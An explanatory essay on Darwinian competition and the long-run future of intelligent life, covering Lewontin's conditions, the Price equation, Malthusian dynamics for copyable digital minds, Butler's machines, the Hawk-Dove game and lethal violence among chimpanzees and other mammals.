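# Darwinian competition and the long-run future of intelligent life

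## What is natural selection, and when does it operate?

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when its variants leave different numbers of copies or descendants and pass on their differences. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain how plants and animals come to suit their surroundings. Other writers have since asked what intelligent life will become if competition among agents continues indefinitely. These agents could be people, families, firms, states or minds running on computers. Those that leave more successors will make up more of the future population, whatever future anyone hoped for. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) asked whether anyone has good reason to trust that evolution will keep leading somewhere desirable.

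An answer needs some biology first, though less than one might expect.

### Three conditions

Darwin built his theory around a "struggle for existence". In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions, and a population will change while all three hold. Individuals differ from one another (variation). Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction). Parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more (inheritance).

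Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not mention genes. For inheritance, they require only a correlation between parent and offspring, which can come from chromosomes, other material in the cell or teaching. The things being selected do not have to be alive either. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced new variants, and under some conditions the faster-copying ones took over the mixture.

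Natural selection doesn't require conflict either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use don't compete for food, but if one divides faster, it will make up a growing share of the flask. Darwin himself used "struggle" for cases with no opponent, such as a plant at the edge of a desert struggling against drought.

Lewontin distinguished between showing that selection can operate at a given level and showing that it does. He found a great deal of theory about selection on molecules, cells, populations and whole communities, but almost no direct verification that it had shaped them. Likewise, selection can operate on firms and machines if they meet the conditions, but how much of their history it explains is still an open question.

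The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several objections that philosophers have raised to the list. If two variants leave the same number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the faster one spreads, even though the second condition fails when read as a simple count of offspring. The conditions can also hold without any change following. Suppose that long-legged wolves have more pups on average, and that their pups have long legs on average. If the wolves with the big litters are exactly the ones whose pups do not take after them, legs need not get any longer. The philosopher Samir Okasha therefore replaces the two conditions with the single requirement that parents with more offspring have offspring with more of the trait.

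Another objection is that Lewontin left out the struggle for existence, which mattered a great deal to Darwin. That seems fair as a historical point, but natural selection doesn't appear to require such a struggle, since a bacterial strain that divides faster will outgrow a slower one even in a broth with plenty of food for both.

### Fitness and drift

A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants it will leave in a given environment. Fitness here does not mean strength, health or merit, as it can in ordinary English.

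A definition of natural selection has to include the environment, because which variant is fitter can depend on it. One of Spiegelman's mutant RNA molecules resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. Lewontin reports that with the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so in a little over eight minutes the mutant multiplied about seventeenfold and the original fourfold. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

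Fitness depends on how many descendants an organism can be expected to leave, so luck doesn't change it. In an example philosophers use, lightning kills one of two identical twins out for a walk, and the other lives to have children. The survivor left more descendants but was no fitter. Fitness also doesn't measure a person's merit. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average, and a finding that women with a university education had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Those figures only describe who leaves descendants under modern conditions.

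Drift is change in a population's make-up through chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with an urn of coloured balls from which a blindfolded person draws the next generation. If the urn is half red and half white, a thousand draws will come out close to half and half, but ten draws will split seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time. If only ten balls are drawn for each generation, one colour may disappear after many generations, and further draws can't bring it back.

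Small populations drift more than large ones. A world of a few great powers or giant firms would be a tiny population in this sense, so luck could determine much of what happens.

A trait can become common without being advantageous. The shells of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* are mostly pink in some places and mostly yellow or brown in others, and biologists have argued since the 1950s over whether local conditions favoured each colour or it became common through chance, or drift. The definition of drift is also disputed. Roberta Millstein, a philosopher of biology, offers a workable test. Under her test, selection occurs when the inherited difference between variants helps cause the difference in their reproduction, and drift occurs when it plays no part.

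### The Price equation

George Price had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory. In 1970 he published an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes a population. In one common form it reads:

W Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of some trait a parent has, w is the number of offspring it leaves, W is the average of w across all parents, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average for the trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right, the covariance of w and z, measures how much parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls this the selection term, and some biologists reserve "natural selection" for this term alone. In the second term, Δz is the difference in the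 trait between a parent and its offspring, and E averages those differences across parents, with more weight on the parents that leave more offspring. This transmission term is zero when every copy is exact, but it can cancel the selection term entirely when copying is biased against the trait.

In a hypothetical population of 100, half have a trait (z = 1) and half lack it (z = 0). Those with the trait leave 1.2 copies each on average, those without it leave 1.0, and copying is perfect.

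- The average number of copies, W, is 1.1.
- The covariance is the average of w times z, less the product of their separate averages: 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05.
- The transmission term is zero, so Δz̄ = 0.05 / 1.1, or about 0.045.

The trait's share rises from 50% to 54.5%. A direct count gives the same result, because there are now 60 individuals with the trait and 50 without, and 60 out of 110 is 54.5%.

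Nobody in the second group was harmed, and its members replaced themselves exactly. But if the two fitnesses stay constant, the trait's share reaches 86% after ten generations and 99% after twenty-five. The change slows towards the end because the covariance depends on variation, and by then almost everyone has the trait.

The long forecast assumed that 1.2 and 1.0 would hold for twenty-five generations, which is not part of the equation. The equation follows from definitions and cannot be used to predict anything by itself. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed it in 2011 as the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that a team must always score one more goal than its opponent. Steven Frank replies in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same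 quantity in a more revealing form. Gardner answers that a child who has never seen football does need to learn that goals decide the game. In arguments about the distant future, the equation is probably most useful as a reminder that anyone who predicts that competition will spread a trait has to explain both why its bearers would leave more copies and why the copies would keep the trait.

A positive covariance does not show that the trait causes the extra copies. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* makes this point about equations of this kind in general. For example, firms with marble lobbies may grow faster only because rich firms can afford both marble and expansion.

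The distinction between selection and drift, or chance, can also depend on the modeller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an imaginary population in which one type leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold ones, and the other type does the reverse. A theorist who can predict the weather may count the change in a warm year as selection, while one who can't may use the same equation and count it as drift.

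### Firms, customs and machines

Nothing in the Price equation is specific to organisms, and Price did not want to limit it to them. In *The Nature of Selection*, an essay written around 1971 and published only after his death, Price (1995) found selection in the rise and fall of firms and products, in changes of grammar and vocabulary, and in the political rise of Macedonia, Rome and Muscovy.

Competition between firms illustrates how natural selection works. Suppose shoemakers use different routines, and one has a cheaper way of stitching soles. It earns more and opens branches that use the same routine, while a rival with a more expensive method closes. After some years, the cheaper routine accounts for more of the world's shoes, even if no manager understands why it is cheaper.

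Customs can spread in two ways. The Hutterites' opposition to birth control spreads because the people who hold it have many children and raise them in the faith. Other customs pass from mind to mind with little effect on family size. Brian Tomasik's essay *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) describes art, ideas and social norms as competing for human attention, so that over time they come to suit human brains much as organisms come to suit a habitat. The two routes can conflict. The Shakers forbade procreation, and a sect with that rule can grow only by persuasion.

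With machines, people do the copying. Engineers reproduce the designs that sell and drop the rest, so buyers' tastes and budgets are part of a design's environment.

Human choices about which shoes to buy and which machines to build can count as selection under Price's general definition, even though they may seem to have nothing to do with Darwin. In the older sense of the word, to select is to pick some items from a set because one prefers them, as a shopper picks apples. In Darwin's sense, nobody picks, and the offspring are new things rather than a subset of the parents. Price's definition covers both senses because it doesn't depend on motives. It requires only that the amounts present afterwards bear a non-random relation to some property the items had before. Random selection fails that test, and Price gave the example of a housewife who would object if she learned that her "Selected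 Eggs" had been picked at random.

On this view, choice can be one of the causes of selection, but an outcome is itself a choice only if someone intends it. Millions of people buying shoes for themselves produce a shoe industry that none of them intended. That outcome is better described as selection. It would be a choice only if a buyer could see the whole industry and had the power to shape it.

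Tomasik adds that much thinking resembles selection carried out in advance, because a person imagines several actions, discards most and performs one. But some thinking involves no trial and error. A calculus student can find where 2 + x − x² is highest by setting the derivative to zero, which gives x = 1/2 without testing any values.

Imitation is harder to classify, because whether it counts as selection depends on the units chosen. Suppose that 50 of 100 equal-sized firms use the cheaper routine. If those firms grow by a fifth while the others stay the same size, the routine's share of the industry rises from 50% to 54.5%, as in the worked example. If instead no firm grows but five of the others copy the routine, its share rises to 55%. This second case involves no selection if the units are firms, since every firm has the same fitness, and the whole change falls under transmission. But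 the change does count as selection if the units are routines, because the cheaper routine has left more copies than its rival.

A claim that "selection" will spread a practice is incomplete unless it specifies what is being copied, such as a whole firm or a single routine. When a firm fails, its other habits disappear too, such as generosity to its staff, whereas a firm that imitates a competitor can adopt one routine and keep the rest of its own. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* notes that imitators also tend to alter what they copy in ways that reflect their own perceptions. Culture can therefore change in a steady direction even if no variant is copied more often than another.

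### The Malthusian condition

Natural selection can operate without scarcity, as it did among the bacteria in the broth, which had plenty to eat. Scarcity changes what happens to the less fit. In the worked example, the group without the trait shrank as a share of the population but stayed at 50 members. If the world had room for only 100 individuals in total, and the shortage affected both groups equally, that group would fall to about 45 members after one generation and about one after twenty-five.

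A population is in the Malthusian condition when it has grown until average income is near the minimum needed to survive and reproduce. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), the political economist whose essay on overpopulation led Darwin to think about selection. Malthus argued that higher wages would let workers raise more surviving children, and the larger workforce would then push wages back down. He was less gloomy than his reputation suggests, and in the essay's second edition he called humanity's prospects "far from being entirely disheartening".

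Over the last two hundred years, the world economy has grown faster than the population, contrary to Malthus's prediction. One reason Bostrom gives for doubting that this will last is that people do not try to have as many descendants as they could. A man who wanted that above all would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved in an environment without contraception and have not yet adapted to the present one. Given time, a stronger wish for children or an aversion to birth control could spread through genes or customs.

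The other reason is that human reproduction is slow. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Digital minds, which run on computers and could be either copies of human brains (uploads) or artificial, would have no such delay. A copy would be an adult as soon as it was made, and Bostrom thinks such a population could double in days or less. Suppose it doubled every week while the economy doubled every year, which would already be extraordinary growth. After ten weeks there would be about a thousand times as many minds but only 14% more output, so average income would have fallen by a factor of about 900. Settling space would not close the gap for long, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only as a power of elapsed time, while unrestrained copying increases the population exponentially.

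The argument depends on unrestrained copying. Bostrom says that income falls to subsistence level if society sets no limit on reproduction. The arithmetic implies that once minds can copy themselves at will, abundance alone would not hold off this Malthusian condition for long.

### From Butler's machines to the long-term future

The idea that machines might take part in natural selection is almost as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who later became a well-known novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius".

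Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler forms. He thought watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also wrote that usefulness to human beings had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. This comes close to stating Lewontin's conditions for artefacts, a century before Lewontin: designs vary, people build more of the useful ones, and each new model resembles the last.

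Butler then asked what would succeed humanity. He thought people were building their own successors by making machines better at regulating themselves each year. He expected machines to keep humans roughly as humans keep horses and dogs, and to treat them well, because machines would still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. That dependence might end, since machinery already helped to make machinery, though he admitted that a "fertile union between two steam engines" was some way off. He closed the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, adding that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how much of this he meant. He reworked the material for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Darwin took offence.

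Modern writing on the long-term future treated the theme less satirically and drew more on economics. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modelled competition among colonists spreading between the stars. Bostrom's 2004 paper applied the argument to minds again, describing how competition among uploads might eliminate consciousness or enjoyment while intelligence and complexity kept increasing. He argued that nobody has strong grounds for ruling this outcome in or out, and that if evolutionary pressures did favour it, only deliberate control over evolution could prevent it.

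## Does Darwinian competition mean violent struggle?

In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin wrote that he used "struggle for existence" "in a large and metaphorical sense", which included one being's dependence on another and, more importantly, success in leaving offspring. His examples range from a literal struggle between two starving dogs over food to a desert plant, which he admitted was really just dependent on moisture. Mistletoe is an even looser example. Its seedlings compete for room when they crowd onto one branch, but mistletoe also competes with other fruiting plants that it may never touch, because birds spread its seeds and a bird that fills up on cherries won't carry them.

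Much of the violence in Darwin's chapter isn't between competitors. He cleared a plot of ground three feet by two and marked every weed seedling that came up. Of 357 seedlings, 295 died, and slugs and insects ate most of them. The seedlings were still competing with one another, and one that tasted slightly worse to slugs would have gained on its neighbours without doing anything to them.

Darwin didn't always follow his own advice, and in the same chapter he wrote of the "great battle of life" and the "war of nature". When he let a small plot of mown turf grow, nine of its twenty plant species died out. He wrote that the more vigorous plants had killed the others, though presumably they had only taken the light and the soil.

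### How "struggle" came to mean combat

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in his *Principles of Biology* in 1864. Wallace urged Darwin to adopt the phrase because readers kept asking who was doing the selecting in "natural selection". Darwin added it to the title of the fourth chapter of the *Origin* in the 1869 edition. That edition also gave the passage on the "large sense" of struggle its own heading for the first time, according to the texts at Darwin Online, but the heading doesn't seem to have done much to prevent misunderstanding. Spencer meant those best suited to their conditions, but in ordinary English "the fittest" means the strongest, which suggests that they survive by fighting. ProSocial World's *The Darwinian struggle for existence is really about balance* calls the struggle for existence one of Darwin's most misinterpreted ideas, and notes that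 he explained it at greater length in *Natural Selection*, a manuscript he never published but shortened to make the *Origin*.

Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave the most famous description of Darwinian competition as violent struggle. In an 1888 essay, he compared the animal world to a gladiators' show in which the strongest, swiftest and most cunning live to fight another day, but he did not recommend that people live this way.

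Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, answered him in a series of articles that became the book *Mutual Aid* (1902). As a young man Kropotkin had travelled through Siberia expecting to see animals of the same species fighting over food. He mostly saw animals dying in snowstorms and floods, and herds and flocks whose members survived by keeping together. He thought Darwin's followers had narrowed the idea of struggle, and he complained that Darwin had merely assumed that competition is fiercest within a species. The complaint has some basis, because when Darwin argues the point, he cites varieties of wheat, sweet pea, sheep and leech, or related species of thrush, rat and cockroach, and never follows the individuals of a single wild population.

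Kropotkin's evidence doesn't take animals out of Darwinian competition, though. If horses that huddle survive a blizzard and solitary horses freeze, and foals take after their parents, then huddling spreads by natural selection. The huddlers have outcompeted the loners by helping one another. His observations count against Huxley's gladiators, but they fit Darwin's wider sense of struggle quite well. (When helping of this kind can last is a separate problem, which biologists treat under kin selection and reciprocity.)

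### Using up a resource and driving off a rival

Ecologists later gave the two sorts of competition separate names. In exploitation competition, rivals affect each other only by using up something they both need. In interference competition, one rival directly stops another from getting what it needs, by fighting, threatening, poisoning or smothering.

A laboratory experiment with algae shows how exploitation works. Diatoms are single-celled algae that build their shells from silicate. Around 1980 the ecologist David Tilman and his colleagues grew two freshwater species together in warm water. Each species needs a certain concentration of silicate to replace the cells it loses. The species that needed less kept multiplying and drew the silicate below the level the other needed, so the other died out. No cell attacked another, and the winner would have behaved the same way if it had been alone.

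Barnacles on the Scottish coast compete by interfering with each other. In 1961 Joseph Connell reported that one species grows over its smaller neighbours or pries them off the rock. Interference doesn't have to cause injury, however. A songbird that sings from the edge of its territory warns others off, and they usually leave.

Darwin's own example of rivals displacing one another involves plants that, like the diatoms, don't fight. If a farmer sows several varieties of wheat together and resows the mixed seed each year, the varieties that suit the soil or bear the most seed will "quite supplant" the others within a few years. Growers who want to keep a mixture of sweet peas have to harvest each colour separately and remix the seed.

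Tomasik treats predation as a further step beyond this kind of competition, one that only some lineages take. Not all lineages can take it, because predators need prey and parasites need hosts.

### Displacement without an attack

Small differences in growth are enough to replace nearly a whole population. Suppose one lineage makes up 1% of the total and grows by 3% a year, while everyone else grows by 2%. The lineages could be families, firms or settlements. Each year the ratio of the fast lineage to the rest rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02, or about 1.0098. That ratio starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 99 to 1, so it must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The time required is

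ln(9,801) / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 942 years.

Most people living through it would notice no change. After a century the fast lineage has 2.6% of the total. It reaches half after about 470 years and 99% after about 940.

The slow lineage hasn't suffered in any ordinary sense. It has grown by 2% every year and ends up roughly 126 million times as large as it started. No finite world could hold such numbers, and the calculation assumes that both growth rates stay fixed. The slow lineage would have centuries to notice that its share was falling, and if it copied whatever made the other lineage grow faster, the decline would stop.

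### The Hawk-Dove game

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who has published on biological and cultural evolution, describes natural selection as "brutally competitive" and writes that most organisms would readily destroy a rival if they could get away with it. The combative reading has therefore lasted beyond the Victorian era. But how often an animal can get away with destroying a rival depends on what it stands to gain and lose, and biologists have a standard way of working that out.

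In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often hold back. Male snakes of some species wrestle without biting, and stags lock antlers rather than stab an opponent in the flank. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price used computer simulations of contests between several fighting styles to show that it could be good for the individual. Textbooks now teach a version with two styles that Maynard Smith developed later.

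Two animals meet over a prize worth 2 units of fitness, meaning that the winner can expect to leave 2 more offspring than it otherwise would. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs 10 units. A "dove" displays but retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 10, an average of −4. Two doves each win half the time and never get hurt. The average gains are:

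| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Plays hawk | (2 − 10) / 2 = −4 | 2 |
| Plays dove | 0 | 2 / 2 = 1 |

In a population of doves, a lone hawk gets 2 from every encounter while the doves get 1, so hawks spread. In a population of hawks, a lone dove gets 0 while the hawks average −4, so doves spread. If hawks make up a share p of the population, a hawk averages −4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 6p, and a dove averages 1 − p. These averages are equal when p = 1/5.

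So in the stable result, animals play hawk 20% of the time. The arithmetic is the same whether a fifth of the animals always play hawk or every animal does so a fifth of the time. An escalated fight requires both sides to play hawk, which happens in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of encounters if animals meet at random. In 64% neither side attacks. As long as the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by that harm, so doubling the prize to 4 would double the share to 40%.

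When an injury does less harm than the prize is worth, hawks take over completely. If the prize stays at 2 but the harm from an injury falls to 1, a hawk averages 0.5 against another hawk and gets 2 against a dove, while a dove would get 0 and 1 against the same opponents. Playing hawk is therefore better whatever the others do. Once every animal plays hawk, they average 0.5 each, which is less than they averaged when injuries were more harmful and half of what they would get if they all played dove. This is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some alternative that was open to them as a group.

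The model assumes that the two animals are evenly matched and meet alone. When eight animals attack one, the attackers can expect almost no injury, even if the weapons are deadly. If they want the victim dead, it cannot avoid harm by playing dove. Chimpanzees attack in roughly this way.

### Killing among chimpanzees

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, pooled five decades of records from 18 communities of chimpanzees and four of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees in 15 of the 18 communities. Researchers had seen 58 of these, inferred 41 from strong evidence and suspected 53. They found only one suspected killing by bonobos.

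Males made up 92% of the attackers. Of the 99 observed or inferred victims, 62 belonged to a different community from their killers, even though chimpanzees rarely meet outsiders and have daily opportunities to attack members of their own community. In attacks between communities where the team knew the numbers on both sides, attackers typically outnumbered defenders eight to one.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people had caused the killing by felling forest or feeding the chimpanzees, or whether killing is an evolved tactic that gains the killers food, territory or mates. Killing rates rose with the number of adult males and with population density, and a model using those two factors had 6.8 times as much support as one built on human disturbance. The community at Ngogo, in Uganda, had the highest rate, though people had never fed its chimpanzees and had barely disturbed its forest.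 At Bossou, the site people had altered most, researchers recorded no killings. Wilson and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees kill to eliminate rivals when they can do so at little risk to themselves. The statistical results depend somewhat on which data are included, however. Only density had a clear effect when Ngogo was left out, and only the number of males did when suspected killings were added.

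In Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*, Ferguson objected that he thought the measures of human disturbance were too crude to detect its effects, which differ from one forest to another. He also noted that outsiders killed 29 grown chimpanzees in 426 years of observation, but 17 of them died in just ten years of fighting at Ngogo and at Gombe in Tanzania. In the other 416 years, such a death occurred about once every 35 years. He added that attackers often killed infants that the theory predicts they would spare. Males stay in their birth group and females leave it, so attackers should spare their own group's sons and their neighbours' daughters, but these made up 13 of the 24 killed infants whose sex was known.

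Wilson and most of his co-authors replied in journalist John Horgan's *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*. They argued that feeding couldn't be the main cause, because killings had occurred at seven of the eight sites where nobody had fed the chimpanzees. They added that competition for food, which Ferguson blamed, is what an evolutionary explanation would predict. But they conceded that they couldn't say definitively whether killing is adaptive. That would require records of who took part in attacks and how many offspring each attacker later had.

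Part of the missing evidence has since come from Ngogo. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that after the chimpanzees there killed many of their neighbours and took over more land, females had more offspring and more of the infants survived. This is the gain in fitness the theory requires, but it comes from one unusually violent community, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in the same years caused it.

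The Ngogo community, which had reached nearly 200 members, began to divide in 2015 and by 2018 had become two groups, a western one with 10 mature males and a central one with about 30, according to Down To Earth's *When bonds break*. Over the next seven years the smaller group killed members of the larger one. SciTechDaily's *Largest Known Wild Chimpanzee Community Breaks Apart After Decades of Unity* (2026) puts the toll at seven adult males and 17 infants, and reports that such splits may happen only about once in 500 years. KIOS's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* (2026) says the cause is still unclear. Because people did not feed these chimpanzees, the deaths weaken the case for blaming human feeding. They also support Ferguson's observation that killing comes in rare bursts. The smaller group's success suggests that a group's total size matters less than who outnumbers whom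 at the moment of attack.

*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* found the two species about equally aggressive overall. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes a death in a clash between groups, so the near-zero 2014 count of killings by bonobos may have been slightly too low, but chimpanzees still kill far more often. An animal can be quarrelsome every day and hardly ever kill, which is roughly what the Hawk-Dove game predicts when a serious fight is too dangerous.

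### Lethal violence across mammals

Chimpanzees are only one species, but Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species. They calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species, including infanticide and cannibalism as well as fights. They found reports of such killing in almost 40% of the species. The average across all 1,024, after adjusting for how closely the species are related, was 0.3% of deaths, or about one in 330.

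Rates of killing varied widely around the average, from uncommon among bats, whales and rabbits to frequent among primates. Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) reports that meerkats were the most violent species in the data, with other meerkats causing more than 19% of deaths. Rates were higher in species that live in groups than in solitary ones, and higher in species that defend territories than in those that don't.

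Gómez and colleagues estimated from humanity's place in the family tree that other humans should cause about 2% of human deaths. Remains from prehistoric bands and tribes gave a similar figure. Rates were higher in many later periods and fell below 2% in state societies, which the team attributed to changes in social organisation.

Ferguson commented on this study too, in Horgan's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*. He pointed out that a figure combining infanticide, murder, execution and war can't show how old war is, and that being able to kill differs from being inclined to. He welcomed the 2% figure, though, because other writers had claimed that 15% to 25% of prehistoric people died violently. His first objection matters much more for the history of war than for whether selection is peaceful, since an infant killed by a rival male is as much a victim of violent competition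 as a soldier killed in war.

A more serious problem is that deaths are a poor measure of force. Gómez and colleagues suspect that their 40% is too low, because many species are little studied. Even a perfect count would miss an animal that starves after a stronger one drives it off good land, because its death would be recorded as starvation. In the Hawk-Dove game with serious injuries, most encounters pass without an attack, but whenever a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets the prize because it might attack. So 0.3% is good evidence that mammals rarely kill their own kind, but it doesn't show that they compete peacefully.

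### When violence pays

The models and the animal evidence agree fairly well that violence spreads only when there is something worth taking and the winner can keep it. Horgan quotes Wilson and colleagues' observation that most fatal fights in nature are between individuals over a highly valuable resource, as when male spiders fight over a chance to mate. A bacterium in a well-stirred broth can't keep food for itself by driving a rival away, because the food drifts to all the others.

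Selection favors an attack only if the attacker's risk is small compared with the prize. Attackers can reduce that risk by outnumbering the victim, as chimpanzees do, by surprising it, or by choosing a helpless one. Retaliation, courts and police raise the risk. Gómez and colleagues link the low rates of lethal violence in state societies to the state's monopoly on legitimate force.

How much an animal gains by killing a rival also depends on how many rivals there are. If 100 animals share a habitat equally and one kills another, the dead animal's share is divided among the 99 survivors, so the killer takes all the risk for about 1% of the gain. If there are only two animals, the killer gets everything. This may partly explain why killing is more common in territorial species, where an animal's real competitors are a few neighbours. It also suggests that two great powers would each have more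 to gain from violence than would each of ten thousand small ones. Crowding can also intensify competition. *Close encounters of the friendly kind* reports that Diana monkeys are more aggressive towards neighbouring groups where the population is dense.

Even when all of this holds, an attacker might do better by putting the same time and energy into growth, like the lineage that grew by 3% a year without needing to attack anyone.

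### Losing without a fight

The slow lineage in that example did well only because the world had unlimited room. In a full world it would shrink, because its members would leave slightly too few successors to replace themselves. The group without the trait also shrank when there was room for only 100 individuals, but the slow lineage would shrink far more slowly. If there is room for 10,000 members in all and the slow lineage starts with 9,900, it loses about one in the first year and never more than about 24 a year. After 942 years 100 are left, and after about 1,400 years there is one.

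Everyone in the slow lineage may have lived a full and comfortable life. Nobody broke a law against killing, and there was no battle the lineage could have won. But if its members wanted their language, their religion or their kind of mind to exist in the far future, they have lost almost as completely as if an enemy had killed them all. Some historians think farmers replaced foragers in parts of the world partly in this way. A ban on violence would have spared the slow lineage a great deal of suffering, but it wouldn't have changed the final count. To keep its place, the lineage would have had to grow faster, persuade the others to limit their growth, or secure a share of the space that faster-growing lineages could not take.

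## What else is selection wrongly taken to imply?

A lineage that peacefully displaces its neighbours can look like an improvement on them, and Darwin sometimes wrote as if it would be one. Near the end of the *Origin* he reasoned that because natural selection works "solely by and for the good of each being", bodies and minds would "tend to progress towards perfection". The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who discusses the passage in Discover's *Creating the Creators*, thought most people still understand evolution this way. People have also taken selection to imply that winners deserve to win, that it works for the good of whole species, that organisms want descendants, and that it soon finds the best design. Each of these ideas has some truth behind it, which may be why they keep returning in forecasts.

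### Progress

Some take past progress as good grounds for expecting evolution, whether biological or cultural, to keep leading somewhere desirable. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. Life on Earth has gone from microbes to beings with minds, and human societies have become richer and more knowledgeable. Bostrom objects that this progress may have been luck, and that even if it was inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue.

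Life's success over more than three billion years could be due to luck. We can't rule this out because of an observation selection effect, which is that only planets where things went well have anyone on them to study the record. Suppose, Bostrom says, that life died out before producing intelligent observers on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Out of a million such planets, 1,000 would have observers, who would all look back on an unbroken rise from microbes to themselves. Observers would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so we can't tell from the record which hypothesis is true.

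Some philosophers reject this reasoning. They count a person's own existence as evidence for any hypothesis that implies more observers, which would favour the optimistic one. Even they would need a further argument to show that the good outcomes so far will continue.

We might learn more from when intelligence evolved on Earth than from the fact that it did. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, since the two processes seem unrelated. Carter concluded that intelligence usually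 takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so nearly every planet's star dies before intelligence evolves there.

On this account, observers arise only where a few very improbable "hard steps" all happen early enough. The chance of completing n steps by time t grows roughly as tⁿ, so where all of them happen, the last tends to come late, on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the time available. More recent models suggest that Earth will stop supporting land plants, and perhaps all life, in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. That puts humanity's arrival 70–80% of the way through, close to the average for three or four hard steps.

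Mills and colleagues propose an alternative with no hard steps. The early Earth could not have supported animals, and each major step may have followed fairly reliably once conditions allowed it. Humans would then have appeared late because the planet took so long to become habitable for them. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, so nobody yet knows how much luck our evolution took.

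Biologists also disagree about whether selection favours complexity. Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, argued that it doesn't. The first living things were about as simple as life can be, a limit he called the "left wall", so they could change only towards greater complexity. The complexity of the most complex organism alive would therefore tend to rise over time even if every lineage were as likely to become simpler as more complex. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and the street, who will probably end up in the street eventually even though he has no preference for it. Bacteria have remained the most common form of life, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors.

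The journalist Robert Wright (1999) replied that Gould had ignored arms races. When a species' predators or prey become more sophisticated, it often has to keep up. Bombardier beetles mix chemicals into a scalding spray and aim it at attackers. Skunks and one species of mouse have evolved ways to make the beetle waste its spray before they eat it. Wright cites measurements of ancient mammal remains by Harry Jerison, a specialist in fossil brains. In North America, relative brain size grew in both carnivores and the herbivores they hunted, but hardly grew in comparable South American herbivores that had no predators.

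*Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce, 2019) tested both ideas on the backbones of 15 extinct relatives of mammals and 35 living mammals. It compared seven models of how the vertebrae had come to differ from one another. Random wandering and a steady upward trend fitted worst. In the best model, complexity rose in steps, at the origin of a group that includes the mammals and again within the mammals. This seems to be a problem for both sides, because something did drive the increase, but only on particular occasions. Other body parts may have different histories. The number of skull bones, for example, fell in the lineage leading to mammals.

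Even if Wright is right about complexity, that doesn't establish progress in anything we value, and he doesn't claim it does. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Does evolution have a moral or spiritual dimension?*, he argues that evolution was likely to produce creatures capable of love, guilt and moral judgement. He adds that this isn't the same as moral progress, and that evolution also produced hatred.

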